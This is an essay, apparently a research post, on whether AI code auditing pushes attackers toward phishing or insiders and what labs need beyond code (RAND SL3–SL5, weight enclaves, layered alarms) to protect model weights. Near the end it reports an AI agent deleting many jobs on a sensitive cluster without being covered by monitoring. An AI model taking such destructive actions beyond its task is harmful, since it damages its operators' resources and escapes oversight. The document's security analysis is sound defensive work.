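In Mandiant's investigations, email phishing has fallen and voice phishing has risen, which is the best candidate for displacement in recent break-in data. Companies have spent years improving their email filters, which can block thousands of similar messages automatically. Mandiant notes that live conversations are much harder for automated controls to stop. Criminals who could no longer get their emails through may have switched to phone calls.

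But the figures don't show that the same people switched. Two groups made most of the calls, and they may never have depended on email. In that case, one set of criminals became busier while another became less successful.

British banks report a similar change. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the fraud detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that fraud using malware or remote access has declined. Meanwhile, scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025. Better technical defences could explain both trends, but so could cheaper AI tools for deceiving people, which would attract criminals even if malware still worked as well as before.

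### Exploits have not become rarer

Exploits' share of break-ins rose in Verizon's latest report, and exploits remained the most common first step in Mandiant's. If better code were already driving attackers towards other methods, exploits should account for a shrinking share.

Attackers have also become faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that the first attack on a flaw now comes before the patch on average, whereas in 2018 it came 63 days after. The software that most victims ran had evidently not become hard to exploit by the end of 2025, so these attackers, like the American criminals who relied on magnetic stripes, had little reason to change routes.

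Even if exploits' share of breaches holds steady, attackers could be moving from one kind of software to another. They increasingly target network devices, for example. Auditing a lab's own code might push skilled exploit writers toward the closed-source products used alongside it, and breach reports would still count those attacks as exploits.

### What would count as displacement caused by AI auditing

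Breach reports mostly give each method's share of break-ins, which can be misleading here. Suppose 320 of 1,000 break-ins a year use exploits, and AI auditing then prevents half of those 320. The table shows the results if none of the blocked attackers switch methods, and if all of them switch and succeed.

| Invented example | Exploits | Other routes | Total | Share through other routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
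| Before auditing | 320 | 680 | 1,000 | 68% |
| Nobody switches | 160 | 680 | 840 | 81% |
| Everybody switches | 160 | 840 | 1,000 | 84% |

When code becomes harder to exploit, the share of break-ins through other routes jumps whether or not attackers change method. The number of break-ins through other routes distinguishes the two cases, but Verizon's and Mandiant's totals also depend on who contributes cases to Verizon and who hires Mandiant.

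Following the same groups over time would give better evidence. Google's Mandiant researchers already track more than 5,000 clusters of attacker activity, so they could check whether groups that relied on exploits in 2025 later turned to phoning or bribing staff. They would also need evidence that those groups had first tried exploits and failed, because the groups might have switched for another reason, such as voice cloning making fraudulent calls cheaper.

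Researchers could also compare companies that audited and repaired their code early with similar companies that did so later. If AI auditing causes displacement, deception and insider attacks should rise first at the early companies, and only after the fixes reach their running systems. Failed attempts count too. If a help desk turns away twice as many impostors as before, the increase is evidence of displacement even if none get in.

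The 2026 reports could not have shown any of this, because their data predate Mythos Preview. If Verizon and Mandiant keep to their usual schedules, their 2028 reports will be the first to cover a full year with such models. Even those may come too early, because it takes time for companies to install fixes and for attackers to learn new methods.

### Why switching is expensive for some attackers

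Offenders tend to stay with methods they know, whereas the simple cost model treats every route as equally open to every attacker. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing finds that career criminals and people who steal for money are the most likely to switch methods, while opportunists often stop offending. Even determined offenders need time to learn a new method, and they commit fewer crimes in the meantime.

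Suppose the group in the earlier example is good at writing exploits but would have to spend $80,000 learning how to deceive a help desk. Its first attack by phone would cost $230,000 instead of $150,000. If the group plans to attack ten companies, however, the training adds only $8,000 to each attack. Learning costs therefore deter an attacker with one target more than one with many.

A gang whose exploits stop working may also be able to avoid the training by buying access from specialists. In 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, one group broke in and passed its access to another, up from 4% in 2022. The median time before the second group had access fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds, which suggests that the groups now arrange the handover in advance.

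Deceiving people on a large scale is also hard. A program can try the same exploit on thousands of servers overnight, but someone who makes 20 phone calls a day needs 50 working days to try 1,000 companies. AI systems that can hold a convincing phone conversation would remove much of this limit.

Turning up in person is riskier still. In April 2025, staff at a British bank called the police about two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and been asked for another £15,000. The roofers had followed the customers to the bank and were waiting outside in their van, where officers arrested them on suspicion of fraud. A burglar or a bribed employee at a lab can also be arrested at the scene, unlike a hacker working from a country that won't extradite him.

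### Criminals and states

CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) attributes 87% of recorded breaches to organised crime and 15% to state-backed groups, with some overlap. Most criminals want money and don't care which company it comes from, so a gang that can't exploit a lab's code may attack another company instead. Botnet operators behave this way, according to Böhme and Moore, gathering at the most careless internet providers and moving only when a provider cleans up. This displacement helps the lab, but a code audit does nothing to discourage gangs that already specialise in deceiving people by phone.

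A state that wants a particular lab's weights has fewer alternative targets, perhaps only a rival lab or a company that hosts a copy, so it is more likely to change its method. It can do so because its intelligence services already employ both hackers and people who recruit spies, and the weights are worth far more to it than the difference in cost between the two routes.

Code auditing can still make a state's job harder. An intelligence officer can use an exploit from their own country and try again if it fails. If auditing closes that route, the state may need to recruit someone inside the lab, and an employee who is offered a bribe can report it.

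## Whether a lab needs full coverage to be secure

A lab that fixes every flaw in its own code still depends on other companies' firmware and cloud services, and on the honesty of its staff. One view is that this leaves the lab insecure, because an attacker needs only one open route and a determined state will find it. Another is that layers of defence and good alarms can make up for open routes, because an intruder has to complete several steps without being noticed. A more modest view is that removing most code flaws is very useful even if other routes stay open, because it stops attacks that scale.

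### The case for closing every route

RAND concludes that strong security against one category of attack does not protect a lab against the others. Spending more on code security can't make up for weak locks or unreliable staff, because attack methods from different categories often give separate paths to the weights. For example, a lab might guard everything well except a forgotten copy of the weights, and a thief who finds that copy doesn't need to get past the other defences.

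*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* applies similar reasoning to rented machines. It argues that a lab's weights are no safer than the companies that host them, so Anthropic had probably broken a commitment to withstand corporate espionage teams at those companies.

Some of RAND's experts were more pessimistic and said that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If they are right, even full coverage fails against such an attacker. Closing every route is therefore most useful against skilled, patient attackers with limited resources.

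### The case for layers and alarms

When a lab has many security controls, no single one has to work every time. An intruder who has deceived the help desk still has to find the weights, get permission to read them and copy them out. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had more than 100 controls, some to stop intruders and others to detect them, covering every stage from first entry to final extraction.

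Some alarms take little effort to set up. For example, the security plans that Anthropic published in October 2024, which are still listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), included fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so anyone who does is worth investigating.

RAND also calls for layered security, with two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer had a 30% chance of failing (an invented figure), all the layers would fail together 9% of the time at SL3, 0.8% at SL4 and 0.007% at SL5. But RAND calls for these layers in addition to defences against every category of attack, because a layer helps only against attacks that pass through it.

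### The case for fixing most flaws anyway

Attackers can use one flaw in popular software against thousands of targets. RAND's examples include the WannaCry ransomware, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and NotPetya, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. States also reuse such flaws across many operations, so each extra attack costs them little. For example, a state that paid $2 million for a flaw and used it on 40 targets would spend $50,000 per target. If the software's maker fixed the flaw after the first attack, the state would have spent the full $2 million on one break-in.

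Bruce Schneier and David Lie, writing on Schneier on Security, come close to this view. They think it is sensible to give the largest software vendors early access to Mythos so they can patch before attackers catch up, but add that about 50 companies can't replace the expertise of the whole research community. ekr (2026), in a draft on AI security policy, is less hopeful and thinks attackers currently have the advantage, despite some progress in securing software with AI.

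This argument is strongest for software that many organisations share. Attackers can use a flaw in a lab's private code only against that lab, so fixing it doesn't prevent attacks on other organisations.

### Five routes with three steps each

Suppose a lab has five routes to its weights, each with three steps, and an intruder has a 50% chance of completing each step. The intruder then has a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of completing any given route. If the routes are independent, the chance of completing at least one is about 49% (1 − 0.875⁵).

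The table also shows a version in which all five routes end with the same step, such as copying the weights out through one guarded connection. The guard on that connection either blocks all five routes or blocks none.

| What the lab does | Intruder gets in, separate routes | Intruder gets in, shared final step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 38% |
| Closes one route completely | 41% | 34% |
| Cuts one early step in every route to 30% | 32% | 28% |
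| Cuts every step to 30% | 13% | 11% |
| Cuts only the final step to 10% | 12% | 8% |

Closing one route completely helps less than anything else the lab could do here, and controls that apply to all the routes, such as network separation, help much more. A code audit closes one route at best if it removes the flaws in a single public website, but it makes a step harder in many routes if it removes flaws that intruders need to gain further permissions once they are inside.

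If all five routes share a final step, the lab can cut an intruder's chance of success from 38% to 8% by strengthening the defence at that step, even with every route left open. Closing four routes completely would still leave the intruder a 12.5% chance through the fifth. If each route had its own final step, the lab would have to strengthen all five steps to get a similar benefit.

### A limit on how fast weights can leave

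*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a shared step. It would put the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks whose hardware limits how fast data can leave. The limit holds even if nobody detects the theft. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second, a thief using the whole connection would need about 231 days to copy them.

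This works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing that data, for instance by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answers out. The number of copies also matters, because an intruder in ten enclaves that held the same model could take a tenth from each and finish in 23 days. A cap on the network also doesn't stop somebody from carrying a disk out of the building, so guards and searches have to cover that exit.

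### Why the steps are not independent

The same attacker attempts every step, so steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose half of all attackers are strong and complete each step 80% of the time, while the rest are weak and complete each step 20% of the time. The average success rate per step is still 50%, and with five separate routes the overall chance of a break-in is 51%, almost the same as before. But strong attackers get in 97% of the time and weak ones 4%. Closing one route lowers the strong attackers' chance only to 94%.

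The average is therefore a poor guide for a lab that expects a state to attack it. Against the weak attackers, the lab is already fairly secure with all five routes open.

Layers can also fail together. If there is a 5% chance that one stolen administrator's login opens every layer, then eight layers fail about 5% of the time instead of 0.007%. Four layers fail about 6% of the time, so the last four reduce the risk by only about one percentage point. Thiergart and colleagues guard against one version of this problem by requiring two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, on each link between sites, so that a flaw in one supplier's device can't defeat both.

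An attacker's chances of success on different routes can also be linked in a way that helps the lab. A clumsy attempt on one route may alert the security team, which then watches the others more closely.

### Weights and insights need different defences

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that weights are too large to memorise or pass on in conversation. A lab can therefore force thieves towards a few exits and guard those heavily. For protecting weights, the most valuable code to audit is probably the small amount that controls these exits and who may use them.

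A lab cannot protect algorithmic insights by guarding one exit in this way. A 50-kilobyte document describing a training method would pass through the cap above in half a second. Many routes to an insight, such as a conversation, have only one step. If five one-step routes each work half the time, independently, then at least one works 97% of the time, and closing one of them lowers this only to 94%.

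Reducing the number of people who know a secret helps more. If each person who knows it has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 92% with 500 people and about 22% with 50. This is the reasoning behind compartmentalizing secrets. The calculation assumes that leaks are independent, but real leaks are not, since one careless team may leak repeatedly.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a lab might reasonably choose the fourth security level for its weights and only the second for its insights. The higher levels for insights disrupt daily work more because they require shielded rooms and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

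This is an uncomfortable choice because algorithmic insights are so valuable. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year of algorithmic progress improves performance roughly as much as tripling a lab's computing power.

### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require beyond code

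RAND's security levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 also needs everything in SL3. The table lists some of the requirements that a code audit can't meet.

| Level | Examples of requirements beyond code |
|---|---|
| SL3 | A programme to detect insider threats, sweeps for hidden devices, approval by several people for sensitive access, tests of physical security |
| SL4 | Hardware limits on outgoing data, isolated storage for weights, a ban on devices near that storage, integrity tests for employees, vetting of investors |
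| SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, mathematical verification of key hardware, personal protection for executives |

Auditing does help at these levels. RAND wants an SL4 lab's security team to be able to discover zero-days, and an SL5 lab to search actively for crucial ones. It wants an SL3 lab to keep the code that touches the weights as small and simple as possible, which also makes a thorough audit more realistic.

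RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier labs, wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026, concentrates on what a lab has to start years in advance so that it could later switch to SL5 within six months.

The proposed design disconnects the whole development network from outside networks (an "air gap"). Staff would undergo graded vetting and work in buildings based on the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret information. Even the most thoroughly vetted would enter the most sensitive areas in pairs. Accelerators would have to prevent the server they sit in from accessing their memory, even if an intruder controlled that server. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor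 for this, and chip makers need years to change a design.

The public couldn't reach anything on the isolated network, so a lab couldn't serve customers from it. The lab would have to move large amounts of data between weight enclaves on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content hidden in training data.

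Work on these standards continues. MATS's *Guy*, a profile of a task force engineer, describes mock SL5 data centres that the team is prototyping in coordination with frontier labs. The agenda for a July workshop at the US standards agency (NIST, 2026) listed talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3.

### The level Anthropic says it has reached

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's assessment of its own risks, explains that Anthropic aims to protect its model weights against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not aim to protect them against sophisticated insiders or against governments that use new chains of zero-days. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop those attackers.

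In RAND's terms, this is roughly SL3 without its full protection against insiders. The company lists ten controls for weights, including hardware security keys, limits on outgoing data and hourly renewal of powerful cloud logins. It withholds its caveats on six of the ten from the public version, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a higher level of security than Anthropic has reached. It calls for security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard if other labs don't. Its own plan for that stage includes "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, and logging all critical AI development so that models can search the logs for threats.

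Anthropic has raised two security concerns that a code audit could not settle. In May, Anthropic (2026) doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. In October, Anthropic (2026) added goals for the physical security of its data centres because it is building more of them.

### What the disagreement is about

Thiergart and colleagues plan for an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A lab that expects such an operation can't assume the attacker will avoid a route because it is difficult. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing would be.

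The grades of attacker are also becoming harder to tell apart. Anthropic (2026) reported on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, and found that AI had largely removed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed operations and individuals. But AI doesn't give an individual a state's spies, legal powers or access to phone networks.

The chance of a break-in depends on how often failed attempts set off an alarm. In the example with five separate routes, suppose the attacker tries them one at a time, and each failure has a 50% chance of alerting the lab, which then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of a break-in falls from 49% to 22%. It stays at 22% even if the attacker has unlimited similar routes, because an alarm will probably end the attack before the attacker can try many of them. Without alarms, an attacker with unlimited routes eventually succeeds.

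It is uncertain whether a lab can reach 50%. FAI, a US think tank, warns that monitoring methods used in ordinary offices may not handle the volume of data in an AI data centre. Spies have also stayed hidden on network devices for more than a year on average.

According to the commentary, Anthropic's August assessment describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake. The company's automated monitoring covered neither the employee who had started the work nor the helper agents involved. Staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared, a clue that a thief who only copied files would not have left.

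Whether a lab needs full coverage depends partly on how many attack routes share a step, such as sending data out of the lab. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting outgoing data. Some considered limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously hamper legitimate use. In a 2025 passage quoted on AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic expected its limits to become low enough to make it very difficult to steal weights before being detected, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

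A shared exit gets harder to maintain as a lab's business grows, because if it serves the same model from three clouds, it needs a strict limit at each one.
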